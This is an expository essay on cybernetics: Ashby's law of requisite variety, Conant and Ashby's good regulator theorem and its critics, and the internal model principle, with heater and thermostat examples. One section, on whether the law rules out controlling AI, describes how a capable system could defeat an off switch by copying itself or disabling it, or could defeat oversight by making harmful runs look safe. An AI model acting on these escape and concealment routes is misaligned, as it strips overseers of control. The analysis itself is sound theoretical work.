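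This result is about extracting work, which is a different task from keeping an outcome within limits. A regulator that senses each disturbance in time to respond doesn't need memory, however complex the pattern of disturbances. For example, a heater that reads an outdoor thermometer can follow a fixed table of settings without any record of past weather. Structural complexity therefore matters most for regulators that have to anticipate disturbances.

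### Management and the problem of counting

Stafford Beer, a British management theorist, made the law a principle of organisation. In *Brain of the Firm* (1972) and other books, he treated managers as regulators who face far more variety than they can match. They can reduce the variety that reaches them, for example by reading summaries, or amplify their own by delegating. In his viable system model, each unit of an organisation deals with local disturbances, and higher levels coordinate the units.

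Both remedies have drawbacks that don't show up in a simple count of variety. A summary helps only if it groups situations that need the same response. A manager who sees only a chain's average sales may lack the information needed to save one failing shop. Delegation reduces coordination. Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam describe a hierarchy of seven people, each of whose behaviour has a complexity of three units. If everyone copies the leader, the group has a complexity of three at every scale up to seven. If the lower levels have some discretion, complexity rises at small scales and falls at large ones, while the total stays at 21.

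A manager who wants to apply the law must also decide how to count disturbances. Suppose a company receives ten thousand complaints, all worded differently, but needs only three replies (a refund, a replacement or an apology). The変variety of the complaints is ten thousand if the company counts each wording separately and three if it groups them by the reply they require. Only the second count shows how many replies it needs. *What is a Systems Approach?* notes in a footnote that the law depends heavily on how disturbances are counted. To count them correctly, the company must already know which complaints require different replies, and that is most of what it hoped to learn by applying the law.

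Finer measurement causes less trouble, because Touchette and Lloyd's bound limits a difference between entropies. Suppose regulation narrows a room's temperature from an 8-degree range to a 1-degree range. Measured in whole degrees, its entropy falls from 3 bits to 0. Measured in tenths of a degree, it falls from 6.3 bits to 3.3. The reduction is 3 bits either way. No similar cancellation helps the company decide which complaints to group together.

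### Does the law rule out control of AI?

*On Controllability of AI* (2020), by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, cites the law, the good regulator theorem and Touchette and Lloyd's bound among results that limit the control of AI. It treats control theory as directly applicable even to superintelligent systems. As a deduction, the argument from the law would be that a controller needs at least as much variety as the thing it controls, that an AI system more capable than people has more variety than they do, and that people therefore cannot control it.

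The first premise is a common paraphrase of the law. *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization* (2014), for example, states that a controller must have at least as much variety as the system it controls. But Ashby proved this only for cases in which different states require different responses. A working off switch is a counterexample to the general premise. If cutting the power stops a system whatever it is doing, that response leads to the same outcome in every row of the table. Even if the system has a thousand bits of entropy, this one response removes them all, and the operator needs no information about what the system was doing. Touchette and Lloyd make the same point about an action that sends both 0 and 1 to 0.

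But the switch has to work in every row. If the system has copied itself to another computer or disabled the switch, cutting the power no longer leads to the same outcome. The system may also act too fast for the operator to respond in time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* counts insufficient reaction time and reach as forms of insufficient variety. In these cases, however, no available response leads to an acceptable outcome, as with a heater too weak for a blizzard, so more switches of the same kind would not help. An argument that a more capable AI would defeat the switch needs evidence about what the AI can do, which the law doesn't supply.

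An operator who wants useful work from the system cannot leave it off all the time. Suppose that one run in a hundred is harmful and the operator must stop only those runs. Identifying them takes only 0.081 bits of information per run on average, however complicated the system is, but that information can be hard to get. If the system can make harmful runs look exactly like safe ones, the operator gets zero bits about harm and can do no better than a fixed or random choice between running and stopping. A more capable system could therefore defeat control by concealing harm, even if the operator has all the responses the task requires.

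The argument is stronger for detailed steering, where thousands of situations each call for a different action. People may be unable to give enough distinct instructions in time, but they can still delegate the choice of actions to the AI, as Beer's managers delegate to their staff, and the AI then supplies the missing variety. The outcome then depends on whether the AI pursues the goals people give it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* lists this goal alignment as a separate condition of control, alongside requisite variety, the ability to set goals and a working control loop.

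## What does the good regulator theorem prove?

The law of requisite variety limits how well any regulator can do, but it doesn't describe how the best regulators behave. In 1970, Conant and Ashby considered regulators that make the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), as low as the circumstances allow, and proved that the simplest of these always responds to the same state of the system in the same way. In symbols, R = h(S), where the function h assigns one response to each state. They called such a regulator a model of the system because its actions are the system's actions "as seen through a mapping h".

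### The set-up

The 1970 paper begins with the five-part scheme that includes disturbances and good outcomes, but the proof uses only the system S, the regulator R and the outcome Z. Each state s has a fixed probability p(s), and a fixed rule ψ turns each pairing of response and state into an outcome, so Z = ψ(R, S). Only the policy can vary. It consists of the probabilities p(r|s) with which the regulator makes each response r in each state s. The probability of an outcome z is then

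p(z) = Σ p(s) p(r|s),

where the sum runs over all pairs of r and s for which ψ(r, s) = z. These probabilities determine H(Z), and a policy is optimal if no other policy gives a lower value. With finitely many states and responses, an optimal policy always exists, because H(Z) changes continuously as the policy changes and the possible policies form a closed and bounded set.

Since the policy depends on s itself, the regulator in effect observes the exact state of the system. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, complains that Conant and Ashby first describe a regulator that works from some other input, then, without saying so, prove their result for one that sees S. A later essay, *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, proves a version for a regulator with imperfect knowledge.

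### A small example

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* illustrates the result with three equally likely states and three responses:

| System state (S) | Outcome if R = r1 | Outcome if R = r2 | Outcome if R = r3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | z1 | z3 | z2 |
| s2 | z2 | z1 | z1 |
| s3 | z3 | z2 | z1 |

Suppose the regulator plays r2 in state s2 and r3 in state s3, both of which lead to z1. In state s1 it tosses a fair coin between r1, which leads to z1, and r2, which leads to z3. Then z1 has probability 5/6 and z3 has probability 1/6, so H(Z) is about 0.65 bits.

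The regulator can improve by favouring r1 in state s1. If it chooses r1 three times in four, H(Z) falls to 0.41 bits. If it always chooses r1, the outcome is always z1 and H(Z) is zero.

In state s2, r2 and r3 both lead to z1, so the regulator can choose between them at random and H(Z) will still be zero. Conant and Ashby's proof first shows that an optimal regulator never chooses at random between actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state, and then removes random choices between actions that lead to the same outcome.

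### Why an optimal regulator never mixes outcomes

The main step in the proof is a lemma that all the responses an optimal regulator ever makes in a given state lead to the same outcome.

To prove this, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes plays r and sometimes r′ in the same state s, and that r leads to outcome z while r′ leads to a different outcome z′. Choose the labels so that z is at least as likely overall as z′. Now change the policy so that the regulator plays r in state s whenever it would have played r′. This moves an amount of probability

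δ = p(s) p(r′|s)

from z′ to z and leaves every other outcome's probability alone. The two probabilities were p(z) and p(z′), and they are now p(z) + δ and p(z′) − δ, which are further apart. Entropy always falls when two probabilities become more unequal, so the new policy has a lower H(Z) than the old one. But the old one was supposed to be optimal, which is a contradiction.

Shannon had already listed this property of entropy in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. The argument needs δ to be greater than zero, so it applies only to states that have positive probability. The regulator's response to a state with zero probability doesn't affect H(Z).

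It also works when the two outcomes are equally likely. In the example, suppose the regulator plays r2 in both s2 and s3, which gives z1 and z2 respectively. In s1, it tosses a fair coin between r1, which gives z1, and r3, which gives z2. Each outcome then has a probability of 1/2, and H(Z) is 1 bit. If the regulator always plays r1 in s1, the probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3, and H(Z) falls to 0.92 bits. Always playing r3 would lower it by the same amount.

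By the lemma, the conditional entropy H(Z|S) is 0 for every optimal regulator, so the state determines the outcome. This condition is necessary for optimality but not sufficient. The regulator that plays r1, r2 and r2 in the three states satisfies it but leaves 0.92 bits of entropy in the outcome, when zero was possible.

The lemma depends on using entropy as the measure of success. Conant and Ashby had also considered the average squared deviation from a target. Suppose that the target is 20 degrees and that on a certain kind of day the heater can produce only 19 or 21. Both have the same squared error, and the average is a weighted sum of the errors in the separate states, so a regulator that tosses a coin between them does no worse by that measure than one that always picks 19. The coin toss does worse on entropy because it makes the temperature less predictable.

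### Removing needless complexity

By the lemma, an optimal policy can randomize only between responses that lead to the same outcome in the same state. Conant and Ashby remove this randomness by picking one of those responses for each state and always using it. This changes no outcome's probability, so the new policy is still optimal. It assigns exactly one response to each state, so R is a function of S, which completes the proof.

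The theorem therefore needs a notion of simplicity as well as one of success. Conant and Ashby called the resulting policy the simplest "in an obvious sense" but didn't define the term. *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* (Thobani, 2024) makes the term precise by measuring complexity as H(R|S), the uncertainty that remains about the response once the state is known. In the example, a regulator that tosses a fair coin between r2 and r3 in state s2 has an H(R|S) of one third of a bit, because it adds one bit of uncertainty in a state that occurs a third of the time. A regulator that always picks r2 there has an H(R|S) of zero. In general, H(R|S) is zero exactly when the response is a function of the state, so an optimal regulator with the lowest possible H(R|S) must have the form R = h(S).

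By this measure, a regulator can be needlessly complex without being random. Suppose it plays r2 in state s2 on even dates and r3 on odd ones. Someone who knew both the state and the date could predict every response, but the state alone is not enough, so H(R|S) is again a third of a bit. The regulator is not a function of S because it also reacts to the date, which has no effect on the outcome.

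Thobani doubts that a regulator with minimal H(R|S) is always the simplest to design, since removing noise may take extra work. A heater with a worn dial might settle at either of two settings, both of which keep the room at the right temperature. A more exact dial would make the heater simpler in the theorem's sense, but it would cost more to make and wouldn't control the temperature any better.

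Nor does the measure always single out one regulator. There are 27 ways to assign one of three responses to each of three states, and three of them bring H(Z) to zero in the example:

| Response in s1 | Response in s2 | Response in s3 | Outcome every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | r2 | r3 | z1 |
| r1 | r3 | r3 | z1 |
| r3 | r1 | r2 | z2 |

All three regulators have an H(R|S) of zero. An engineer might prefer the one in the second row because it needs only two settings, but the proof gives no reason to choose it over the others.

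For some tables, the appeal to simplicity is unnecessary. An optimal regulator can be needlessly complex only if the same outcome appears more than once within a single row of the table, as z1 does in the row for s2. In Ashby's heated room, with the weather as the state, the three heater settings always produce three different temperatures, so no row repeats an outcome and every optimal regulator is a function of the weather.

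### The assumption of a unique best outcome

Conant and Ashby also assumed that all optimal policies produce the same outcome probabilities, p(Z), though the proof doesn't need this. Two optimal policies must have the same H(Z), but they could reach it with different probabilities. Conant and Ashby explained that allowing for such cases would complicate the proof without changing it in any essential way.

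The example violates this assumption. The regulator can make the outcome always z1 or always z2, and the entropy is zero either way. The theorem still holds, because every regulator in the table of solutions is a function of the state.

The proof doesn't need the assumption. The lemma compares an optimal policy with an altered version of itself, so it doesn't matter whether some unrelated policy does equally well with other outcomes. The step that removes needless complexity also starts from a single policy and preserves that policy's p(Z). The argument therefore applies separately to each optimal policy. A regulator still can't choose randomly between policies that produce different outcomes, because the lemma rules out mixing outcomes in the same state.

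### What the authors said about their theorem

In the first of four comments after the proof, Conant and Ashby concede that some regulators are just as successful as the simplest ones without being models. They say these regulators "are all unnecessarily complex". The coin-tosser in state s2 is one example. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, conclude that Conant and Ashby's paper doesn't strictly establish its title claim, because the title refers to every good regulator. Thobani likewise argues that if a good regulator exists, the proof shows that some good regulator is a function of S, but not that all of them are. Critics also dispute whether such a function deserves the name "model", even for the regulators that the theorem does cover.

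Conant and Ashby also concluded that a designer looking for a good regulator need consider only functions from S to R. In the example, this replaces an infinite range of probabilities with 27 candidates. The number of candidates can still be enormous, since ten regulator settings and twenty system states give 10²⁰ functions.

The designer also cannot always shorten the search by choosing the best response to each state separately. In a house with a weak heater, for example, the temperature might be 14 degrees in a frost and 20 on a mild day whatever the heater does, while on a cool day the heater can produce either. If half of all days are mild, 30 per cent bring frost and 20 per cent are cool, then choosing 20 on cool days gives the two temperatures probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and H(Z) is 0.88 bits. If the regulator chooses 14 instead, each temperature occurs half the time and H(Z) is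 1 bit. Choosing 20 is therefore better, but only because mild days are more common than frosts.

This house also illustrates what happens when p(S) changes. If the climate becomes colder, so that half of all days bring frost and 30 per cent are mild, the regulator should now choose 14 degrees on cool days. The optimal h has changed although the heater works as before. Conant and Ashby wrote that if the statistics of S change slowly, the theorem still applies over any period in which they are nearly constant, and the best regulator is then a "time-varying model" of the system. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* similarly notes that the argument makes no assumptions about p(S). Some function of S is optimal whatever the probabilities are, but the probabilities can affect which one. They don't affect it in the three-by-three example, because a policy that always produces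 z1 is perfect however often each state occurs.

The proof doesn't mention the inputs to the regulator or the system, so Conant and Ashby took it to cover both a regulator that gets its information through S and one that senses the disturbance D directly. Wentworth remarks that the theorem becomes trivial in some arrangements, such as feedback control. If a regulator's only input is S and it has no source of randomness, its response is a function of S however well it regulates.

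Conant and Ashby thought that the modelling was stronger when the regulator senses the disturbance directly. The disturbance d then produces both a state φ(d) and a response ρ(d), and the theorem gives

ρ(d) = h(φ(d)) for every disturbance d.

Two machines with a common input thus have outputs that correspond through h. In the example of the hunter and the pheasant, the bird's approach affects events both inside and outside the hunter's brain. For an ideal hunter of the simplest kind, one could calculate the events inside from those outside. Conant and Ashby compared this relation to the one between two black boxes, which an observer judges only by their inputs and outputs.

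Conant and Ashby described the regulator in this arrangement as a homomorphism or isomorphism of the system, and the paper's summary mentions only isomorphism. But the proof doesn't show that h gives each state a different response, as an isomorphism requires. One of the optimal regulators in the example plays r3 in both s2 and s3.

If the table meets the distinct-outcomes condition, a perfect regulator responds differently to each state, as the law of requisite variety implies. The example fails that condition because the column for r3 contains z1 twice.

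### The conclusions for engineering and the brain

At the time, people were building models of the air traffic around New York, the hormones of pregnant sheep and the flow of money between banking centres. Conant and Ashby observed that people who commissioned such models hoped they would help but couldn't rule out that another method was better. They believed the theorem changed model-making "from optional to compulsory", so someone who wanted to regulate the traffic at an airport could start with a model without fearing that the work would be useless. They added that the designer need not build the model deliberately, because it could also develop as the regulator improved.

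This goes beyond the proof. The theorem describes the finished policy of an optimal regulator, and an airport's controllers are unlikely to have one. If the regulator in the example mistakenly plays r2 instead of r1 one time in a hundred when the state is s1, H(Z) is only 0.03 bits. That is excellent regulation, but it isn't optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), which compares the theorem with later results, also lists the lack of any explicit claim about stability as one of the theorem's limitations. Engineers usually need to know whether a system will settle down after a disturbance, as well as how predictable its outcomes are.

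Conant and Ashby had greater hopes for brain science. As far as they knew, others had suggested only that the brain might work by building models of its environment. They thought a proof that it must do so would provide the basis for a "theoretical neurology" and let researchers predict ways of working that experimenters could look for. Two centuries earlier, people had assumed that whatever the heart did was the right way to pump blood, but modern engineers understood pumping well enough to measure the heart's efficiency. In their view, it was now similarly settled that the brain models its environment, and scientists could measure how efficiently it does so.

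The proof does not deal with learning, although the paper's summary includes the claim that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming such models. The proof compares complete policies, each of which already has a response for every state, so it would apply equally to a brain that acquired its policy through practice and to one that had it from birth.

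## Does the proof support the claim in the title?

The proof supports only a narrow claim about how the simplest optimal regulators respond. It doesn't show that every good regulator is a model in any ordinary sense, or that it contains one. Yet much of the paper's influence comes from its title. A comment on Wentworth's essay put the paper's citations at 1,317, and *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* later put them at over 1,700.

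### How people cite the theorem

Thobani names several researchers who treat the theorem as proof that intelligent behaviour needs an internal model. In 2013, the psychologist Martin Seligman and three co-authors cited it in arguing that the brain must build and use a model of its physical and social environment. By a model they meant something that lets people form expectations and simulate possible futures, which is far more than a function from states to responses. In 2020, Atkeson cited it in advice to new robotics graduate students to show that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model.

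Many paraphrases also change the verb. The title claims that a regulator must *be* a model, but *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* (2025) says that a regulator must *contain* a good approximation of the system. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the view that minds are computations, also uses "contain". It rejects an argument that machines which regulate their surroundings must have internal models and may therefore be conscious, but it disputes only the step from models to consciousness. It accepts that regulation requires internal models, which Conant and Ashby didn't prove. *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) also introduces the theorem as a claim about internal models, but its formal statement covers only the simplest optimal regulators, and it notes that the original theorem assumes perfect knowledge of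 the system.

The paper is hard to check. The mathematician John Baez wrote in 2016 that he got stuck on its non-standard notation and couldn't find a clear statement of its hypotheses and conclusion, so he offered his own guess at the core of the theorem. Alfred Harwood, who wrote *A Straightforward Explanation* and *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, thinks the result is neat but is about random variables and entropy and has little to do with models.

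### A door as a model of the weather

Conant and Ashby count R as a model of S whenever R = h(S), and they place no restriction on the function h. Suppose someone wants to keep a wine cellar at a steady temperature by choosing how far to open its door:

| Weather (S) | Door shut | Door ajar | Door open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard frost | 12° | 8° | 2° |
| Cool day | 12° | 11° | 10° |
| Hot day | 12° | 17° | 25° |

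The only policy that brings H(Z) to zero is to keep the door shut in all weather. The response is then a function of the weather, because h assigns "shut" to every state, so a door nailed shut is a model of the weather by the 1970 definition. It would also be a model of the price of gold, since its position is equally a function of that. But I(R;S) is zero, so the door's position provides no information about the weather.

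Thobani makes the same point with a golf green sloped so that the ball rolls into the hole at any putter angle between 60 and 120 degrees. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator of the simplest kind, but it doesn't model the position of the hole.

A regulator can also satisfy the definition by copying the state, as in Wentworth's example of a regulator that takes in S and returns S. Suppose a cable turns a heater's dial to match an outdoor thermometer. The dial shows the outdoor temperature exactly, but nothing in it would help anyone predict tomorrow's weather or work out how warm the room would be at another setting.

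The definition of a model doesn't separate good regulators from bad ones. In Ashby's heated room, a heater that is off in a frost, low on a cool day and high on a mild one produces temperatures of 8, 20 and 32 degrees. Yet its setting is a function of the weather, just as the perfect regulator's is, so it also counts as a model.

Conant and Ashby had a stronger definition available. Their paper quotes one from Hartmanis and Stearns (1966), which applies to machines that have inputs, internal states and outputs. One machine is a homomorphic image of another if corresponding inputs always take corresponding states to corresponding states, and also produce corresponding outputs. The condition on states is

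δ′(h₁(s), h₂(i)) = h₁(δ(s, i)),

where δ and δ′ give the next state of each machine, h₁ matches their states and h₂ matches their inputs. The theorem doesn't establish anything like this, because its proof doesn't consider how one state leads to the next. In Ashby's machine with five states, for example, a regulator might give one response to a, b and c and another to d and e. That would satisfy the definition in the theorem, although Ashby had used this very grouping to show how lumping states together can destroy a machine's pattern.

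In the paper's defence, it states its definition openly, and Ashby had always held that models come in degrees. The nailed door is a model of the lowest degree, just as the Rock of Gibraltar is a model of the brain. The correspondence is much closer under the distinct-outcomes condition, because a perfect regulator's responses then identify the system's states.

If we accept such a broad definition, the conclusion about the brain loses most of its interest, because the brain might model its environment only in the sense that the door models the weather. Thobani prefers to reject the definition. He suggests that a genuine model must yield predictions about the system that an agent can use to succeed at a task.

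### What the regulator can see

In the paper's first diagram, the regulator receives the disturbance D, but the proof gives it the state S, which makes the conclusion look trivial.

Wentworth thinks Conant and Ashby probably intended something better, and the proof still works if the regulator's input determines the state exactly. Suppose that a still day at −2 degrees and a windy day at 3 degrees draw heat from a house at the same rate. A regulator that senses temperature and wind separately could respond differently to the two days. If S is the rate of heat loss, the simplest optimal regulator responds to both in the same way, as if it had calculated the heat loss and then discarded the readings. This result is more substantial than the one for a regulator that receives S directly.

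But it fails when the input leaves some doubt about the state. The earlier regulator, which can flip a 0 or a 1 or leave it alone, has a sensor that is wrong one time in ten. When both states are equally likely, its best policy is to follow the sensor. When S is 0, it therefore leaves the system alone nine times in ten and flips it one time in ten. Its response is a function of the sensor reading but not of S, so an optimal regulator with no needless randomness can still fail to be a "model" of the state.

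Most real regulators have imperfect information of this kind. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) call the spirit of the 1970 paper inspirational but doubt that the theorem is relevant to neural networks, partly because its premises are so unlikely to hold in real settings. Later versions of the theorem handle imperfect information by replacing the state with the posterior.

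### When steady means bad

The proof measures success by the entropy of the outcome, H(Z), which doesn't depend on whether the outcome is good. *A Straightforward Explanation* recounts an example from Daniel Scholten's primer on the theorem, in which a thermostat almost always brings a room to 350°F (177°C). The thermostat regulates the room very well by the entropy measure.

Minimising entropy can also make a regulator choose a bad outcome when a better one is available. A commenter on Wentworth's essay imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. If a regulator tries to clean them, it only sometimes succeeds, so the outcome varies. Doing nothing leaves the streets always full, so H(Z) is zero.

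The house with the weak heater shows the same problem. In the colder climate, where frosts are more common than mild days, H(Z) is 0.88 bits if the regulator chooses 14 degrees on cool days and 1 bit if it chooses 20. The regulator that counts as good under the theorem therefore leaves the house at 14 degrees on cool days, when it could have warmed the house to 20.

A reviewer of Thobani's paper suggested that Conant and Ashby may have seen narrowing the range of outcomes as the hard part and choosing its centre as a separate matter. This is reasonable for a water bath with an adjustable dial. Harwood likewise argues that low entropy is often necessary for reaching a goal, though not sufficient. A thermostat could keep a room at an average of 25 degrees while letting it range evenly from −25 to 75, but a narrower range around 25 would be better. In the cold house, however, the two aims conflict,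 because the policy that makes the temperature more predictable also makes it too low more often.

Wentworth proposed a way to turn the aim of maximising utility into that of minimising entropy. The utility, U, is a number that measures how good each result is, with a constant subtracted so that it is never above zero. Each result is then given random coin flips with a total entropy of −U bits. A biased coin can supply any fraction of a bit. Worse results come with more randomness, so avoiding them helps a regulator minimise entropy.

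In the cold house, one could flip a fair coin whenever the temperature is 14 degrees, but not when it is 20, and count the result of any flip as part of the outcome. If the regulator chooses 20 degrees on cool days, the house is at 14 degrees half the time, so the temperature contributes 1 bit of entropy and the coin an average of 0.5 bits, for a total of 1.5 bits. If it chooses 14 on those days, the house is at 14 degrees 70 per cent of the time and the total is 0.88 + 0.7 = 1.58 bits, so the policy with the lowest entropy is now the one that warms the house.

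The two aims still don't match exactly, as another commenter pointed out, because the spread of the results also adds entropy. If the coin is biased and adds only half a bit, the totals are 1.25 bits for the warm policy and 1.23 for the cold one, so the cold policy again has the lower entropy. To correct this, the commenter made the amount of randomness depend on each result's probability, which is awkward because the policy itself affects that probability. With finitely many states and responses, one can simply multiply all the penalties by a number large enough to outweigh the spread, which can never add more than the logarithm of the number of results.

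Wentworth conceded that the 1970 proof doesn't cover his construction. That proof requires the state and the response to determine the outcome completely, and with the coin flips they don't. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* allows random outcomes in its proof, so it can cover the construction. The entropy measure is therefore less limiting than it first appears, if someone builds the goal into Z beforehand.

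### How much depends on simplicity

The last step of the proof excludes optimal regulators that are needlessly complex. If simplicity means a low H(R|S), as Thobani proposes, this comes close to assuming the conclusion, because H(R|S) is zero only when R is a function of S. Beyond that, the proof shows only that some function of S always does as well as any random policy.

That addition still has some content, because randomness is useful in other settings. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who follows a fixed pattern will lose to an observant opponent. Conant and Ashby describe the system as the regulator's opponent, but p(S) stays the same whatever policy the regulator follows. Because this opponent never adapts, the regulator gains nothing by being unpredictable.

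Without the appeal to simplicity, the title's claim is false even if any function counts as a model. This is why Virgo and colleagues write that the paper "doesn't strictly succeed, even in its own terms".

The reliance on simplicity weakens the argument about the brain in particular. Conant and Ashby limited their claim to a brain that is both successful and efficient, but the efficiency that matters to an animal is presumably saving food, time or nerve cells. Harmless variation in its movements raises H(R|S) but may not use more of any of these.

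### Behaviour and structure

The theorem makes a claim only about a successful regulator's behaviour, meaning which responses follow which states. It does not establish whether the regulator has a model inside it, which is what people usually want to know. As *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* points out, the theorem implies nothing about the regulator's internal structure except that it must be able to produce the behaviour.

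One controller for the heated room could follow a card listing three heater settings: high in a frost, low on a cool day and off on a mild one. Another could be a computer that uses data on the weather, the walls and the heater to predict the room's temperature at each setting, then picks the setting that brings it closest to 20 degrees. Both always choose the same setting, so the theorem holds equally for both, but only the computer calculates how each setting would affect the room.

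The difference matters when something changes. If the owner insulates the walls, the computer can find the new settings once someone enters the new figure for heat loss, but the card is useless until someone works out the settings and rewrites it. Li and colleagues give a similar example, a noughts and crosses program that could predict every board position perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table. They think it unhelpful to say this program has a model of the game. They add that the crucial question about an AI system is often whether it will still perform well in new situations, and accuracy on familiar inputs doesn't settle this.

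Wentworth's main complaint is about this gap between the title and the proof, and he wrote that the paper might have "the most misleading title and summary" he had ever seen in mathematics. On his reading, it proves that certain regulators behave exactly like one that first reconstructs the state and then chooses a response, but a regulator can behave this way without reconstructing anything. His repaired version reaches a conclusion about the regulator's internal structure by limiting what the regulator can remember.

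Conant and Ashby didn't hide this limit, since they compared the regulator and the system to black boxes. Another defence is that the model may be implicit. Engineers worked out how heaters affect rooms and built that knowledge into the thermostat, much as evolution built facts about the environment into animals' instincts.

This defence may explain where a regulator's good behaviour came from, but it places the model in the engineers' minds or in the history of the species rather than in the regulator. It also makes the claim almost impossible to test, since any successful device would count as having an implicit model. By contrast, an engineer can inspect an automatic anti-aircraft gun to see whether it calculates the aircraft's future position. Some designs might do so and others might not, and the theorem can't be used to predict which will work.

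### Time, feedback and the thermostat

A commenter on *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* found it hard to think of any practical system that fits the theorem. The theorem's set-up doesn't include time, the outcome has no effect on the system, and the regulator never observes the outcome. A thermostat differs on all three points, because it senses the outcome and its responses change what it senses next.

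In the discussion of *A Straightforward Explanation*, Richard Kennaway argued that this means the theorem does not cover any control system that senses the variable it controls. Harwood replied that one could join copies of the diagram, one for each moment, so that the temperature at one moment affects the heater's setting at the next. Kennaway objected that time is continuous and that a diagram with endless copies is only a disguised loop. Another participant answered that samples taken often enough can represent a continuous process.

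Joining up copies can represent a thermostat, but the 1970 proof doesn't automatically carry over. If the state at noon includes the room's temperature, that state depends on how much the heater ran at eleven. The policy therefore changes p(S), which the proof holds fixed. Conant and Ashby suggested that their variables could include earlier values, so that the theorem would cover regulators with memory. One could then treat a whole day's weather as a single state. But in the proof, the regulator has access to the entire state at once, so the morning's heating could depend on that evening's frost.

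Feedback also reduces how much information a regulator needs. Kennaway pointed out that a thermostat would work just as well if someone replaced the heater with one twice as powerful. It would switch the heater off sooner. In Ashby's heated room, a regulator that responds to the weather would have to allow for the heater's new power. If it kept its old settings, the room would reach 32 degrees in a frost and 26 on a cool day.

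The theorem fits open-loop controllers better, since these don't measure their results. One participant gave the example of a dishwasher, which runs its programme without checking whether the plates are clean. Kennaway thought such devices worked only because a person inspects the results and adjusts the settings, and that calling them controllers made no more sense than calling the screws in a piece of furniture a controller. Someone else proposed controlling a house's heating using only outdoor measurements and a good model. Kennaway replied that the model would need to include the walls, the heater, the neighbouring rooms and even the pets, and that the owner would still need a thermometer to calibrate it.

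Harwood called the theorem a toy model and didn't claim to have a practical example that would meet every complaint. He said he was interested in what the theorem might contribute to a theory of agents, not in building better thermostats. For systems that change continuously over time, he recommended a different result, the internal model principle.

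## What does the internal model principle add?

The internal model principle adds time, feedback and a regulator that senses the outcome, all of which the 1970 theorem leaves out. Control engineers usually call the regulator a controller and what it regulates a plant. In 1976, B. A. Francis and W. M. Wonham considered controllers that drive the error to exactly zero and still do so when the plant changes slightly. They proved that such a controller must use feedback from the regulated variable and contain "a suitably reduplicated model of the dynamic structure of the exogenous signals". Bin, Huang and colleagues quote this statement in their 2022 review of the principle, *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*. The exogenous signals are the disturbances the controller must cancel and the targets it must follow. "Reduplicated" means that a controller that regulates several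 variables needs a copy of the model for each. The proof covers linear systems, in which the effects of separate inputs add up.

### Three controllers for one room

Suppose that it is 10 degrees outdoors and the target indoors is 20. Let y be the room's temperature on a scale where 0 means 10 degrees and 1 means 20, and let u be the heater's input. The room obeys

dy/dt = −y + u,

so it loses heat in proportion to y and gains heat in proportion to u. Engineers write this plant as 1/(s+1), where s stands for differentiation with respect to time and 1/s for integration. The target is a unit step, which jumps from 0 to 1 when someone turns the heating on and then stays at 1.

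A proportional controller with a gain of 9 sets u = 9(1 − y). The room settles where y = 9(1 − y), which gives y = 0.9, or 19 degrees. The error of 0.1 can't disappear, because with no error the heater would get no input and the room would cool. A gain of 99 would cut the error to 0.01, but high gains also amplify sensor noise and can make slower plants unstable.

An open-loop controller fixes u at 1. The room then settles at exactly 20 degrees without any sensor, but only while the heater works as the designer expected. If the heater ages and delivers 10 per cent less heat, the room settles at 19.

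The last controller is an integrator, which follows the rule

du/dt = 1 − y.

The heater's input u rises while the room is too cold, falls while it is too warm, and stops changing only when y is 1. It settles at 1 with the new heater and at 1.11 with the aged one. The room reaches 20 degrees in both cases, and nobody has to measure how much the heater has aged.

| Controller | Error with new heater | Error with aged heater |
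|---|---|---|
| Proportional, gain 9 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Fixed input of 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Integrator | 0 | 0 |

The integrator is the "model" that the principle requires. A constant target w obeys dw/dt = 0, and once the error is zero, the integrator obeys du/dt = 0, which is the same equation.

A controller that senses only the error needs such a copy because it receives no outside signal when the error is zero, yet it must still generate the input that keeps the room at 20 degrees. A change in the heater changes which constant input the room needs, so the controller must be able to generate any constant, whereas the open-loop controller can generate only one.

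The conclusion would be false without requiring robustness. Sontag points out in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* that a system whose output is zero whatever its input regulates perfectly but contains no model. The wine cellar with its door shut is nearly such a system.

The algebra gives the same result. If the controller is C, the plant is P and the target signal is W, the error is E = W/(1 + CP). A unit step is W = 1/s, and the s in the denominator makes it persist. With C = 1/s and P = 1/(s + 1), that factor cancels, leaving an error of (s + 1)/(s² + s + 1), which dies away. The plant could supply the cancelling factor instead, but then a slight change in the plant might prevent the cancellation. *Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For* gives a similar derivation and asks whether it does more than show that one notion of containing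 a model is equivalent to another. That is a fair question about the algebra, but an engineer can also use the principle to decide which component to add.

### What the controller copies

The controller copies the source of the signals, which engineers call the exosystem, not the plant. The integrator contains no values for the room's heat loss or the heater's power, but its designer still needs to know something about the plant to keep the feedback loop stable. Any positive rate of integration works in this room. If a slow sensor adds a second lag, making the plant 1/(s+1)², a rate above 2 produces growing oscillations. In a worked example from Purdue University, the error also grows without limit because the loop is unstable.

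Different signals require different models. Suppose the outdoor temperature rises and falls regularly, which adds sin t to the right-hand side of the room's equation. Without any control, y swings by 0.71 either side of its average. With the integrator, which models a constant signal, it swings by 1, so the integrator makes the swing larger. A controller with C = s/(s² + 1), which contains an oscillator of the right frequency, removes the swing completely. The controller also needs an integrator to keep the average on target.

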